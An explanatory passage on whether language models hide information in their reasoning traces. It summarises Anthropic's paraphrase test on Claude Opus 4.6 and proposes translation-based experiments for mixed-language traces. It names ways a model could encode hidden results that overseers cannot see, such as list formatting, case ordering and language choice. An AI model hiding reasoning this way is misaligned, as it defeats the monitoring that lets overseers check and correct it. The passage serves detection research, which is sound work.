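A more serious possibility is that a trace contains information that no reader would see, whatever languages they know. For example, a model could use a bulleted list to record one intermediate result and a numbered list to record another. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 for this with paraphrases:

1. The researchers took 11,000 mathematics transcripts with reasoning traces from the model's reinforcement learning.
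2. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reword the traces, which should keep the stated reasoning but erase most information hidden in word choice or punctuation.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the Opus 4.6 base model on the original traces and another on the paraphrases.
4. They compared the two copies on AIME 2025, with 16 attempts at each question.

The copies performed very similarly, so whatever the paraphrases removed contributed little to the model's performance. Anthropic concluded that most of the useful information in the traces was probably in a form people could understand.

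The test covered only mathematics and used a version of the model from shortly before the final one. It would miss a code that survives paraphrasing, such as one based on the order in which the model considers cases. It also measures what a new copy can learn from the traces, which is not quite the same as what the original model used while reasoning.

Translation could serve the same purpose for mixed traces. A researcher would fine-tune one copy of the model on the original mixed traces and another on versions translated entirely into English. A third copy, trained on paraphrases that keep each part in its original language, would show the effect of rewording alone. If the translated traces worked as well as the paraphrases, the choice of language probably carried no important information.

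If results get worse after translation, the foreign words may have been more precise or easier for the model to reason with, so the decline would not prove that the model was using a secret code. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) swapped reasoning traces between languages and found that the traces' quality and usefulness varied considerably with the language of the prompt.

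To separate these explanations, the researcher could choose at random which words are foreign while keeping their proportion the same. If the model used "therefore" in Chinese for one result and in English for another, this would destroy the code but preserve the meaning and the mixture of languages. A drop in accuracy would then be much stronger evidence of hidden information, as long as traces with equally unnatural wording but the original language choices did not cause the same drop.
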